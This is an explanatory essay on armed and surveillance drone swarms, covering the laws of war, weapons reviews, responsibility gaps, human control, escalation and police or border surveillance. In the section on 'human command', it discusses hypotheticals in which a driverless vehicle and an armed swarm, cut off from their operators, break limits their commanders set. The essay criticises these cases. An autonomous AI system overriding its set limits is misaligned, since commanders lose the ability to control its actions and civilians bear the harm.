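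Roff and Moyes base this on Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that its drafters expected people to use their judgement on each attack, at the tactical level, where soldiers plan and carry out particular strikes. A general's approval of a campaign would not be enough. The more places and hours one "attack" covers, the less its commander can know about each of them. Roff and Moyes also fear that autonomous weapons will gradually broaden the meaning of "attack". A government could then promise that its swarms comply with the law while the law required less and less human judgement.

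But commanders have long authorised attacks on groups of targets. An artillery officer who orders fire on a tank column doesn't approve each tank individually, and Roff and Moyes themselves accept that one attack can involve several targets. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 similarly treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks.

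This precedent is weaker for a swarm that has to search. The 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, or how it could tell that a tank belonged to the original formation. The White House had recently given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and the article argues that the update should settle such cases.

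Our commander chose targets even less specifically than that brigade did. The artillery officer knows that the column exists, where it is and roughly what surrounds it. The order to attack military vehicles in the district only describes the targets, so any vehicle that fits the description becomes one. The historical practice therefore supports treating the three vehicles in the factory yard as one attack, but not adding the bridge and the school. Article 51(5)(a) supports the same conclusion because it prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. Its drafters had area bombing in mind, which is less precise than drones that each hit one vehicle. Even so, it would be strange if a commander could merge scattered targets in a town simply by issuing one order.

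### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This *weapons review* can establish whether a swarm's sensors can distinguish tanks from buses, how the swarm behaves when messages are lost and whether a stop order reaches every drone. Reviewers can also attach conditions, such as no use in towns. They can't establish that the mission in our example is lawful, because they don't know when the families will come home.

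The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. For a swarm, this covers more than it first appears to:

- *Software.* A new recognition model changes target selection directly. It may make fewer errors overall and still mistake more white pickups for military vehicles, so a better average score doesn't remove the need for a review. Scaleout's plan to send retrained models to whole swarms "without manual intervention" would be hard to reconcile with the ICRC's rule.
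- *Size.* A review of ten drones says little about fifty if the radio network becomes congested or the operator receives five times as many proposals. A mathematical proof that holds for any number of drones can help, but only for the property it covers.
- *Membership.* If the only drone with a heat camera crashes, the remaining nine may be worse at recognising people near a target. A replacement with a larger warhead changes the expected harm.

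Lawyers can't hold a new review whenever a drone crashes during a mission. A state could instead approve a range of configurations in advance, such as six to twelve drones with specified software versions and at least two working heat cameras. The swarm would stop attacking if it fell outside that range, and the state would need a new review before using it in that configuration. A change to navigation software might also require a review, because the drones' routes determine which vehicles they find, but fixing a battery gauge normally would not.

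Such a range works only if engineers have tested the combinations inside it, including the worst ones. The software must also stay the same between updates. If it keeps learning during the mission, the swarm at 2.40 may behave differently from the one the reviewers approved.

### Existing law or new rules

Some lawyers think the existing rules are enough. The rules apply to any technology and take account of circumstances, so the same swarm may be lawful against warships at sea but unlawful in a town. *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, notes that the drones needn't understand the law themselves, but commanders must make sure they operate within it. Others go further and argue that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but doesn't say a person must perform it, and that software might one day do it as well or better.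 The ICRC rejects this because the duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and a person always decides to launch.

The ICRC agrees that existing law imposes strict limits, and that rigorous weapons reviews should lead states to many of the restrictions it proposes. It argues for new rules because states disagree about what the existing ones require. The dispute over whether to count one attack or six supports this argument, because two conscientious commanders could read the same articles and reach opposite conclusions about the school.

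Earlier treaties show that states can agree on more specific limits. States restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996 and, when most of them found that inadequate, banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a weapon falls outside the ban only if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target and fitted with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

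The ICRC's proposals would simplify the decision at 2.20 by restricting autonomous weapons to situations without civilians. The swarm would have to stop attacking as soon as the families drove in, although existing law might still permit the strike on the bridge. Under the simpler rule, however, an enemy could shelter from swarms by keeping its vehicles near civilians, and the attacker would have to use weapons that a person aims.

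The proposed limits on area, duration and number of strikes would also make the dispute over the meaning of "attack" less important. In a ten-minute mission confined to the factory yard, the commander would be judging the same three vehicles in the same surroundings whether lawyers counted one attack or four.

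## Moral arguments over armed swarms

An attack can satisfy the law of war and still kill people nobody meant to kill. Moral philosophers ask who, if anyone, deserves the blame. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a *responsibility gap* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens) credits the term to Andreas Matthias, who wrote about learning machines in 2004. If a machine keeps changing its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, its makers and users can't predict what it will do, so Matthias thought it unfair to blame them for it.

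Sparrow (2007) asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. He argues that the programmers and the commander who sent the aircraft are less responsible for its choices the more autonomous it is, and that the machine itself cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

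*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies that Sparrow's picture is incoherent, because it treats the machine as making genuine decisions but not as responsible for them. This is a good objection to his aircraft example, but a swarm can raise the same problem of responsibility even if none of its machines makes genuine decisions.

### A harm that nobody programmed

Suppose ten armed drones search a district for an enemy supply convoy. Farmers there own the same old army trucks as the enemy, but usually drive them singly, so the designers have added a safeguard. Each drone follows three rules:

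- stay at least 300 metres from the next drone;
- fly low over any truck that the camera can't identify;
- attack army trucks only if five or more are driving in a close column and a second drone detects the same column.

Families are leaving a nearby town in farm trucks, well spaced along the road. The drones spread out above them and fly low over the first few trucks. The frightened drivers brake, the trucks behind catch up, and soon a dozen are driving in a close column. Two drones detect the column and attack, killing nine people.

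No drone was programmed to bunch up traffic, and a test of one drone might have shown only a driver slowing down. The operator chose the district and the type of target, but not those trucks. The harm resulted from emergent behaviour, and a rule meant to protect farmers contributed to it.

The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for deploying weapons whose behavior they can't predict. Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible if they use a weapon that they knew, or should have known, might cause unpredictable deaths. The philosopher Susanne Burri similarly holds that conscientious commanders deploy autonomous weapons only where they can establish that the weapons' attacks will be permissible.

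*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) doubts that commanders can always establish that they control an outcome. It discusses Johannes Himmelreich's test, under which a commander controls an outcome if giving a certain order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and withholding the order would prevent it. But the commander has to know which situations are relevantly similar. If she doesn't know that low-flying drones make traffic bunch up, for example, she has no reason to treat a road with widely spaced farm trucks as more dangerous than an empty one.

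Blame for the nine deaths therefore depends on what people could have found out. If the drones had bunched up traffic in an exercise and the commander had read the report, she is to blame. If nobody had tested the group above a busy road, whoever skipped the test or approved the swarm without it is to blame. Nobody is to blame only if competent people had tested the group thoroughly and still had no reason to expect the effect. The deaths would then resemble an accident with a faulty shell, which people don't usually treat as a reason to ban artillery. Real gaps in responsibility may thus be rarer than Sparrow's argument implies, although an army that uses a swarm has more ways to claim that it couldn't have known.

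Miller also argues that several people can share responsibility. He describes a soldier who reports a man planting a bomb, analysts who confirm it from drone video, a commander who gives the order and an operator who fires. Each is responsible for their own act and, jointly with the others, for the death. The drones in a swarm can't share responsibility, because they don't hold a common purpose in the way these people do, even when one drone's output triggers another's attack.

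When responsibility is shared, the programmer who wrote the low-flying rule, the tester and the commander may each have acted in ways that looked reasonable, and each can blame the others. To address this, Miller would create roles that assign responsibility in advance. An army could make a named officer responsible for testing the whole swarm near civilian traffic, so that failing to do it would itself be an offence. He would also allow criminal liability for the military unit, with heavier penalties for commanders than for subordinates.

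Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a machine does. A general would then have a strong reason to ask questions before agreeing. The arrangement ensures that someone is held accountable for the harm, but agreeing in advance can't make a person guilty of something they could neither foresee nor prevent.

These replies don't fully close a narrower gap in criminal law. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a court may find neither in anyone who worked on the swarm. The state could pay compensation, but they argue that this doesn't replace punishing individuals, because criminal trials also declare that an act was wrong.

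### When an unpredictable swarm is still under control

Miller argues that unpredictability need not rule out meaningful human control, because control comes in degrees. A weapon that can learn may still be under acceptable control if it doesn't learn during the mission, carries little explosive, has a short range, receives good sensor data and operates where there are no civilians. He also considers what is at stake, such as a country's survival. Ten small drones might qualify when attacking a trench in an area that civilians left long ago, but not when flying above a road with families on it.

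Switching off learning is a weaker safeguard for a swarm than for a single weapon. The drones above the road learned nothing in flight, but they still created the column they attacked. For swarms, Miller's list needs another condition, that engineers have tested or limited what the group can do as well as what each drone can do.

Miller would ban weapons that nobody can override, and he finds it hard to see why anyone would design one. The reason is that an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and a weapon that depends on that link may then fail its mission. An army that accepts Miller's ban therefore has to accept losing some missions to jamming.

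*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control, neither of which requires a person to approve every attack. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the *tracing* condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and that they may have to answer for what it does.

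A simple way to check for tracking is to change one morally important fact and see whether the behaviour changes. The drones above the road would have attacked the column whether it carried shells or children, so they fail this test. Miller thinks software can only follow substitutes for moral reasons, such as a rule to shoot only at armed figures in light blue uniforms with nobody close by. A close column was a fairly good substitute for "military" until the drones themselves caused one to form. The Swarm Forge trial showed a similar mismatch, because the white pickups resembled targets but were civilian.

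Tracking also has to hold for the whole group, so a swarm fails the condition if even one drone misses an order to halt.

The swarm also fails the tracing condition, even though an investigator could easily list the people who worked on it. The programmer knows the three rules but has never seen the road, while the commander knows the road but not how the rules interact. For the swarm to pass, at least one of them would have to know both, for example from watching it fly above real traffic, and have the power to keep it away from roads.

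The two conditions show why having a person in the loop isn't enough. An operator who gets six seconds to judge each target may do very little to help meet either condition, and a swarm confined to an empty stretch of sea might meet both even if nobody approves its attacks. But neither condition sets a threshold for how many reasons a system must respond to or how well a person must understand it, so they are more useful for finding faults in a swarm than for certifying one.

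### What the person is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the purposes of control and give the person three roles:

- a *fail-safe actor* stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them;
- an *accountability attractor* keeps in place the conditions under which a court can hold someone criminally responsible;
- a *moral agency enactor* ensures that a person, and not an artefact, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

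One proposal would, by default, require a person either to find the target or to choose it from several that the software suggests. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Swarming, learned decision-making and long loitering times would all favour the stricter default. Several missiles may still coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank if a person has ordered them to destroy "that specific line of enemy tanks", because the person has in effect picked the targets. A missile that searches a box on the map for something to hit does not meet the default.

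They support this with the history of Brimstone, a British missile. An early version that could only find its own targets didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let crews select targets with a laser. This shows that at least one air force saw a practical need for human selection, even with a missile that doesn't loiter.

The main objection is that people may be unable to perform these roles. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that moral agents need adequate knowledge and must make decisions that are their own. Targeting software narrows the options within seconds, by a process the operator often can't inspect. Time pressure adds to automation bias, because people fall back on quick, automatic reasoning and may approve an attack without really deciding on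 it.

If Schwarz is right, the second role becomes dangerous, because a court could punish someone who had little power over the outcome. Amoroso and Tamburrini anticipate part of this problem and require understandable displays, explanations of the software's choices, and training, but explanations take time to read. The objection is weaker for a slow search with a few targets than for a swarm that sends an approval request every few seconds. Schwarz's evidence on how people reason comes from general research on people and computers, so it gives good grounds for concern but can't show how often swarm operators would fail.

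### "Human command" instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would stop asking people to supervise machines so closely. They build on *mission command*, a practice with Prussian roots in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. A commander would give a machine its mission in the same way, and the machine could pass parts of it to other machines. (An earlier proposal by Devitt used the same name for a different idea, in which people set out permitted actions in advance, much as patients do in directives about their medical care.)

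Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can attack, and gives up much of the speed for which armies buy autonomous machines. They also argue that there is no accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions always precedes deployment. But the road example has such a chain too, and the chain doesn't establish that anyone in it deserves the blame.

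The only illustration Hepworth and colleagues give is a fictional evacuation. A driverless vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital, under orders to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves it afterwards, and they present this as mission command working as it should.

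The case looks quite different if the machine is an armed swarm and the limit is a ban on attacks within 200 metres of a school. The swarm loses its link and breaks the ban to pursue the wider mission, and the commander finds out later. A lieutenant who did the same would have to explain it and might face a court martial, and would know this beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues concede that machines can't take part in mutual trust, and that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding of a mission. Mission command among people depends heavily on both trust and understanding.

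Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly criticize a Dutch proposal to exercise control mainly when planning an attack. A state owes civilians care throughout the attack, but this approach lets it give up, at launch, the means to provide it. "Command" describes how armies work better than "control" does, and it may suit unarmed transport well. For an armed swarm, command would need limits that the software can't relax when a message fails to arrive.

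### Dignity

These arguments would matter less if swarms never made mistakes, but the dignity argument would still apply. Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that even enemies must recognise one another as persons, and that a decision to kill must be compatible with that recognition. In his view, when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, nobody decides whether the person it hits should live or die. The philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, whom Schwarz discusses, adds that people can feel pity and show mercy, even towards an enemy. A soldier may spare an exhausted conscript out of pity even though the law allows him to shoot, but a drone that matches the conscript to a target profile can't feel that pity.

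Burri replies that an algorithm is no more disrespectful than a lion that hunts its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this view reduces killing to a check on whether the target is legitimate, and leaves out any judgement about the value of the target's life. The lion is also a poor comparison because nobody built it and sent it to kill.

A harder objection is that soldiers already kill people anonymously in war. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the men in it, and a soldier who shoots out of hatred hardly shows respect. Defenders of the argument can reply that the gunner at least decided to fire at those men at that place and time. That difference is real, but it seems small if the complaint is that nobody considered the victim as a person.

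The argument also applies to only some armed swarms. It doesn't cover attacks on unmanned radars or other drones. If a person picks the target and the software only chooses which drone attacks, a human has still made the decision that Sparrow asks for. But if the swarm picks among several people, a man may die because he happened to be nearest to the drone with the fullest battery. Lower error rates wouldn't remove that objection, because it concerns values rather than performance.

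### The case for armed swarms

Most arguments for armed swarms are predictions, which evidence could support or refute. One is that swarms would put fewer soldiers at risk. Miller describes how Ukraine, short of soldiers and conventional fighter aircraft, came to rely heavily on armed drones. This is evidence for drones in general rather than swarms in particular, because a remote pilot can already work at a distance from the target. A swarm would reduce the risk further if it let fewer people do the same job, or if it replaced troops who would otherwise attack on foot. The public evidence that swarms need fewer people is modest, since a typical Swarmer mission used three people for three drones.

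The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines could fight more carefully than people, since they needn't protect their own lives and so could hold fire in doubtful cases, and they don't act out of fear or anger. He also listed "daunting problems" in recognising targets and didn't take success for granted. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a machine with a better average record than soldiers can still make disastrous mistakes that a person would easily avoid. In adversarial tests, where researchers look for inputs that fool a system, image software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, and every drone in a swarm may make the same mistake.

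Nobody appears to have published a comparison of civilian harm from armed swarms and from soldiers on similar missions, so the claim that swarms are more precise remains untested. Greater precision wouldn't guarantee restraint, because people choose how much civilian harm the software allows. Miller writes that Israel seems to have used AI-enabled targeting in Gaza with a very permissive threshold, which put tens of civilians at extreme risk for a single target.

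David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks having to write such thresholds down is an advantage. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* (2026), he argues that commanders could assign weights to military gain and civilian harm, and that the software would log how it applied them. The commander who set the weights would answer for mistakes. In 2014, a commission Omand chaired judged it impossible to program lethal autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. He has since changed his mind because of progress in AI, but he cites no test in which a weapon applied such weights correctly.

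A log that outsiders could read would be an improvement on a soldier's memory of three seconds under fire. But it wouldn't settle the case of the families on the road. It would show that the drones had detected a column and applied the weights exactly as the commander had set them.

The case for autonomy is strongest when a ship or base must defend itself against a mass attack. Omand imagines a British or French warship in the Strait of Hormuz with only seconds to respond to an advanced swarm. Miller accepts that operators needn't judge each attacker in such a case, provided they can call off the defence before it starts and at any time during it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow this kind of supervision for weapons such as Israel's Iron Dome, which are purely defensive and aimed at objects.

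They disagree about attackers with people on board. Miller's example is a large formation of crewed fighter aircraft, and he admits that the software might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's. The Patriot incidents that Enemark discusses show that this danger is real. Armed forces already use automatic defences, which is good evidence that they can work. But this supports fast defence against swarms, which an army can have without owning an attacking swarm.

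### Easier wars and faster escalation

If a government can attack without risking its own soldiers, it may attack more readily. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention this concern but give it less weight than the duties on which they base their three roles. Miller notes that the United States carried out drone strikes in Pakistan, a country with which it was not at war. The strikes fit the concern, but the drones had remote pilots, and nobody can know whether, without drones, the United States would have sent commandos, fired missiles or not attacked at all. The same argument also applies to cruise missiles, so it supports political limits on the use of force more than a special objection to swarms.

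The risk of escalation depends more directly on how swarms work. Two hostile swarms might patrol opposite sides of a border, each programmed to treat the loss of two drones as an attack and fire back, a rule its designers could sincerely call defensive. If a gust blew two drones in one swarm into each other, that swarm would fire across the border, and the other would lose drones and fire back. If each shot took two seconds, the swarms would fire four times before an operator who needed eight seconds to understand the situation could intervene.

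Keeping a person in control would slow attacks to a speed that people can follow, which Amoroso and Tamburrini regard as protection against accidental wars. Speed makes escalation dangerous, but it also makes automatic defence useful. A partial solution is to let the software shoot down incoming drones but require a human order to strike anything across the border. The danger is so far theoretical, since there seems to be no documented clash between opposing swarms that escalated in this way.

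### Spread and mass killing

Governments also worry about who else will get swarms. Omand states, without giving a source, that Russia and China have already fielded weapons that use lethal force with no human in the loop. He argues that Europe can hardly deny its own forces the technology. Hepworth and colleagues, by contrast, say it would be hard to name a fully autonomous weapon that anyone has deployed successfully. According to coverage of a 2021 UN report cited by Miller, a Kargu-2 drone tracked and attacked fighters in Libya in 2020 without human intervention. This disagreement is a reason for caution about any argument that a country has to catch up.

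Armed groups might benefit from swarm software even more than states. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb needed remote operators for 117 quadcopters. If software replaced most of those operators, a small group could launch a large attack with few trained people. There appears to be no public evidence that an armed group has used drones that coordinate with one another. A group would still need money and organisation to buy or hide the drones, but it could copy existing software for almost nothing.

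Zachary Kallenborn argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because of how many people they could kill and how poorly they would distinguish civilians from soldiers. The term usually refers to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A nuclear bomb kills everyone within a certain distance, whereas a swarm has to deliver a separate charge to each person or group, so the harm depends on how many drones someone can build and launch.

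The short film *Slaughterbots* made a similar idea famous in 2017. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released it during the debate over a UN ban. In the film, a salesman presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and fire a small explosive into the victim's head. He claims that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and students.

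Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, replied that armed forces were already working on ways to jam, shoot down and trap small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a ban would cover those drones, because they choose their victims quite accurately. Russell and three co-authors answered that autonomous weapons could still become weapons of mass destruction, since one person could launch any number of them.

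The two warnings differ on the point Scharre raises about accuracy. Kallenborn is concerned about swarms that can't tell people apart, while the film depicts swarms that can, so better recognition would reduce the first danger and increase the second.

Parts of the film are realistic. In 2018 a Swiss government drone centre fired a three-gram shaped charge at a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. The Economist judged in 2017 that drones couldn't yet coordinate as they do in the film but might before long. Since then, small teams of drones have reportedly attacked trenches in Ukraine, but no one has publicly demonstrated a swarm that uses facial recognition to find and kill particular people.

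The salesman's price is harder to believe. Half of a city of one million is 500,000 people, so at that price each drone could cost only 50 dollars, even if every one killed someone. The largest Swarmer test reported in 2025 had 25 drones. Current swarms are therefore very far from the scale in the film, although that could change as drones get cheaper. But a massacre would take far fewer drones than killing half a city. Chicken wire may protect a building whose owner expects an attack, but it doesn't protect people in the street.

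## Swarms used for surveillance

Even without warheads, the ten drones can find people, follow them and record where they went. Armies, border guards, police and rescue services have reasons to want such a swarm. Outside war, nearly everyone the swarm films will be a bystander.

### What more drones add

One drone can watch one street closely or a whole district occasionally. How occasionally depends on the *revisit time*, the interval between two looks at the same place. In the ideal case:

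revisit time = area ÷ (number of drones × swath width × speed)

The *swath* is the strip of ground that a drone's camera covers as it flies. With a 200-metre swath and a speed of 36 km/h, one drone covers 7.2 square kilometres an hour, so it needs about 208 minutes to cover 25 square kilometres. Twenty drones need about 10 minutes. Someone walking at 5 km/h can get 17 kilometres away in 208 minutes, but less than 900 metres away in 10. A single drone could therefore notice a new tent or a parked truck, while twenty could also narrow down where a missing walker has gone.

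Real swarms cover less ground than their size suggests because drones turn, overlap and run out of power. If drones spend as long charging as flying, it takes forty to keep twenty in the air. *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (2026) allows for recharging by rotating teams of drones, with a cycle just long enough for them to observe a chosen share of the points on a map. If that share is 90 per cent, a tenth of the points may go unseen, and a schedule that repeats exactly could miss the same tenth every time.

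Surveillance also depends on how quickly images reach the operator. *Multi-UAV Routing for Persistent Intelligence Surveillance & Reconnaissance Missions* (2017) treats delivery time, the delay before data from a site reaches the control station, as a separate measure. If the drones must fly back to deliver their images, a swarm might photograph a crossroads every ten minutes and still give its operator a view that is half an hour old.

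A group of drones can also look from several sides at once, so a person hidden from one drone by a wall may be visible to another. But watching people continuously leaves fewer drones to cover the area. If five of the twenty each stay with one person, the other fifteen need about 14 minutes to cover it.

### Following someone from drone to drone

Suppose drone A is following a white car that disappears under a bridge, and drone B then films a white car coming out the other side. Software has to decide whether it is the same car, but many white cars look alike from above.

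Tracking can fail even with one camera. According to *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), a tracker may assign a new identity to a vehicle that disappears for a few frames. Matching objects between drones is harder, according to *CARNet* (2026), because the angle, rotation and scale also change. Methods that rely on appearance struggle with dense groups of similar objects. *Beyond Appearance* (2026), which deals with pedestrians, states that earlier methods built for two cameras often fail with more complicated arrangements.

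*A Topology-Aware Spatiotemporal Handover Framework for Continuous Multi-UAV Tracking* (2026) describes using timing and geography to rule out cars that couldn't have made the journey between two sightings. If a car needs at least twenty seconds to pass under a bridge, software can reject a match that appears after five. This check still can't distinguish two white cars that come out a second apart.

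Errors accumulate as tracking of a car passes from one drone to the next. At a hypothetical accuracy of 95 per cent per handover, and if errors are independent, the swarm would follow the right car through ten handovers only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). A wrong track would look as continuous on a map as a correct one, so a commuter could be wrongly recorded as having visited a suspect's house.

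### False matches in a crowd

Suppose police fly cameras with face-matching software over 100,000 people, 10 of whom are on a wanted list. The software recognises 90 per cent of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These figures are also illustrative.

| | People | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 10 | 9 |
| Not wanted | 99,990 | about 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 109 |

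About 100 of the 109 alerts are wrong, even though the software wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the people who aren't wanted. This happens because so few people in the crowd are wanted. If 1,000 of them were on the list, the same software would produce 900 correct alerts and about 99 wrong ones.

Scanning the crowd repeatedly can increase the number of people wrongly flagged. A swarm that scans the whole crowd every ten minutes checks each person six times an hour. It would wrongly flag about 600 people in that hour if errors were independent from one check to the next, but the same 100 people each time if errors depended only on each person's face. The real number would probably be between 100 and 600.

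An officer who has to clear 109 alerts may not examine any of them properly, because of the same workload problems that affect target approval. People who are wrongly flagged may be stopped, questioned or searched, and they may come disproportionately from some groups. EU lawmakers warn in the recitals to the AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, that inaccurate identification can have discriminatory effects, particularly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability.

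### How a person comes to look like a threat

Software can also make someone a suspect without matching a face. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) examines how this happens when people work with drone swarms in a crisis. Longo, a researcher at Tilburg University, wrote the report for STEADFAST, a Dutch project developing teams of people and drone swarms for armed forces and first responders. He argues that operators see sensor readings that software has already filtered, merged, scored and ranked for display, and never the disaster itself.

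A surveillance swarm can cause the behavior that its software scores as suspicious. In a hypothetical case, a nurse leaves a closed pharmacy in a flooded town at night with a bag of insulin. The software gives her 30 points for being out after dark and 40 for leaving a closed building, for a total of 70. It shows a red "suspicious" icon at 80. When the drones come closer, she hurries away from them, and the software adds 20 points for evasive movement. The operator sees a red icon with a score of 90.

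With different weights or labels, the system could have classified her as a casualty or a helper from the same readings. Longo wants developers to decide who defines such labels, and to ask whether one data-fusion system is meant to find both "victims" and "enemy forces". He would also have the display show conflicting readings and mark guesses as such, so that the operator would at least know that nobody had seen what was in the bag.

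Longo's report reviews other people's research, so it can't show how often operators misjudge someone because of a display. His general point is still hard to dispute, since a person can only question what the screen shows.

### Military reconnaissance

The best evidence of swarms that watch people comes from armed forces. The British Army's eight-drone experiments included reconnaissance, and Dstl names intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance among the forward tasks it has in mind for swarms. Israel also reportedly used a swarm in Gaza to search for groups firing rockets.

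Surveillance can protect civilians. In the earlier example, a swarm that kept watching the district would have filmed the families driving back. But surveillance also makes up the first three of the six steps in military targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An unarmed swarm can carry out those three steps and send the coordinates to an armed drone, which needs no other information to attack.

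A surveillance swarm may start to be used for targeting without any new drones or software, simply because its data goes to a new recipient. Longo argues that people should keep control over why a swarm collects information, which categories count as relevant to targeting and who receives the results. One practical check would be to require whoever orders an attack to examine the original pictures. Otherwise, that person could order a strike based on a label that an analyst added to flag something for a second look.

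### Borders

ROBORDER, an EU-funded research project that began in 2017, aimed to develop swarms of flying, floating and ground robots for border surveillance. Its funding shows that governments were interested in such swarms, but it does not establish that border guards have used one.

At sea, a swarm could find a crowded boat before it sinks. The sighting could lead to a rescue or an interception, depending on who receives the alert and what their orders are. Longo similarly argues that technology can move between uses. For example, a system designed to map floods could later support border surveillance. He presents this as a possibility that governments should plan for, and doesn't document a swarm that has been repurposed in this way.

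### Policing

The most detailed public record of citywide tracking from the air comes from *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruling on the use of crewed planes. In 2020 a contractor flew several planes over Baltimore for six months. They took an image every second, each covering about 32 square miles. In good weather they recorded around 90 per cent of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day.

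Each person appeared as a single pixel. Between 15 and 25 analysts followed these dots to and from the scenes of murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. Their reports could include where people had been before the crime, where they went afterwards and whom they met. The contract also let the contractor link the images to street cameras, gunshot detectors and licence-plate readers, any of which could help identify the people being tracked.

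A swarm could do similar surveillance from a lower altitude, with several viewing angles and much sharper pictures. But it would have to solve the handover problem, which a single plane largely avoids because its camera covers 32 square miles at once. Baltimore is therefore good evidence of what police can do with a record of everyone's movements, but little evidence of whether a swarm could produce one.

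### Disaster response

Rescue attracts the least opposition of any use. Swarms can search places that are dangerous or impossible for people to reach, and Longo accepts that the benefits are real. He is more worried about the people a swarm doesn't detect. If rescuers come to treat the swarm's map as complete, someone under rubble or indoors may get no help because no icon marks their location.

The technology for assessing casualties from the air is still immature. In one experiment Longo cites, software estimated heart rates from drone footage with an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and failed altogether in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected the results. Much of this research uses healthy volunteers with simulated injuries and tests what a drone's sensors can measure rather than how a swarm coordinates.

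A search and rescue team would rather check twenty warm rocks than miss one child, so its engineers should set the software to report anything doubtful. The same setting would be dangerous in other uses, such as policing. If police reused software that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of people, a crowd of 100,000 would produce about 2,000 false alerts.

### Consent, protest and reuse

Nobody can ask 100,000 people for consent before flying over them, and residents can refuse only by staying indoors or moving away. Public debate is the usual substitute. Baltimore held none before it first tried aerial surveillance in 2016, and residents learned of it from news reports months after it began. For the 2020 flights, police held one public meeting, cancelled two because of the pandemic and streamed two presentations on Facebook. A city board approved the contract, which a private foundation paid for,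 the day after the second stream.

Longo distinguishes acceptance, meaning that people tolerate a technology, from legitimacy, which requires a justification that can be offered even to those who object. He warns that advertising drones mainly as life-savers can win acceptance while leaving their other uses undiscussed.

Surveillance may also keep people away from demonstrations. Reason's *Appeals Court Rules Aerial Police Tracking of Citizens Violates Fourth Amendment* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security used drones to watch the protests that followed George Floyd's death in 2020, though it doesn't describe the drones as a swarm. The AI Act's recitals state that live identification can create a feeling of constant surveillance and deter people from assembling. This is the lawmakers' judgement rather than a measurement, but it is reasonable, because a protester under twenty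 drones can't tell whether they are there to count the crowd, match faces or follow the organisers home.

Data collected for one purpose can also serve another. An audit by the Policing Project at New York University found that once Baltimore's contractor had kept images for one investigation, nothing prevented the police from asking to use them in another. Longo expects that readings of operators' brain activity or heart rate, which some systems would use to prevent overload, could later influence promotions or disciplinary cases.

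### The security case

Some uses of a surveillance swarm are easy to defend. If a child is missing near a river, cutting the revisit time from three and a half hours to ten minutes could save her life. The search is for one person, ends when somebody finds her, and doesn't require anyone to keep the pictures.

Surveillance is harder to judge when police use it to investigate a crime that has already happened. When a stranger shoots someone and drives off, police may have no suspect, but stored images let them trace the car. This works only if the cameras were already recording everybody, so police can't get this benefit without intruding on the public.

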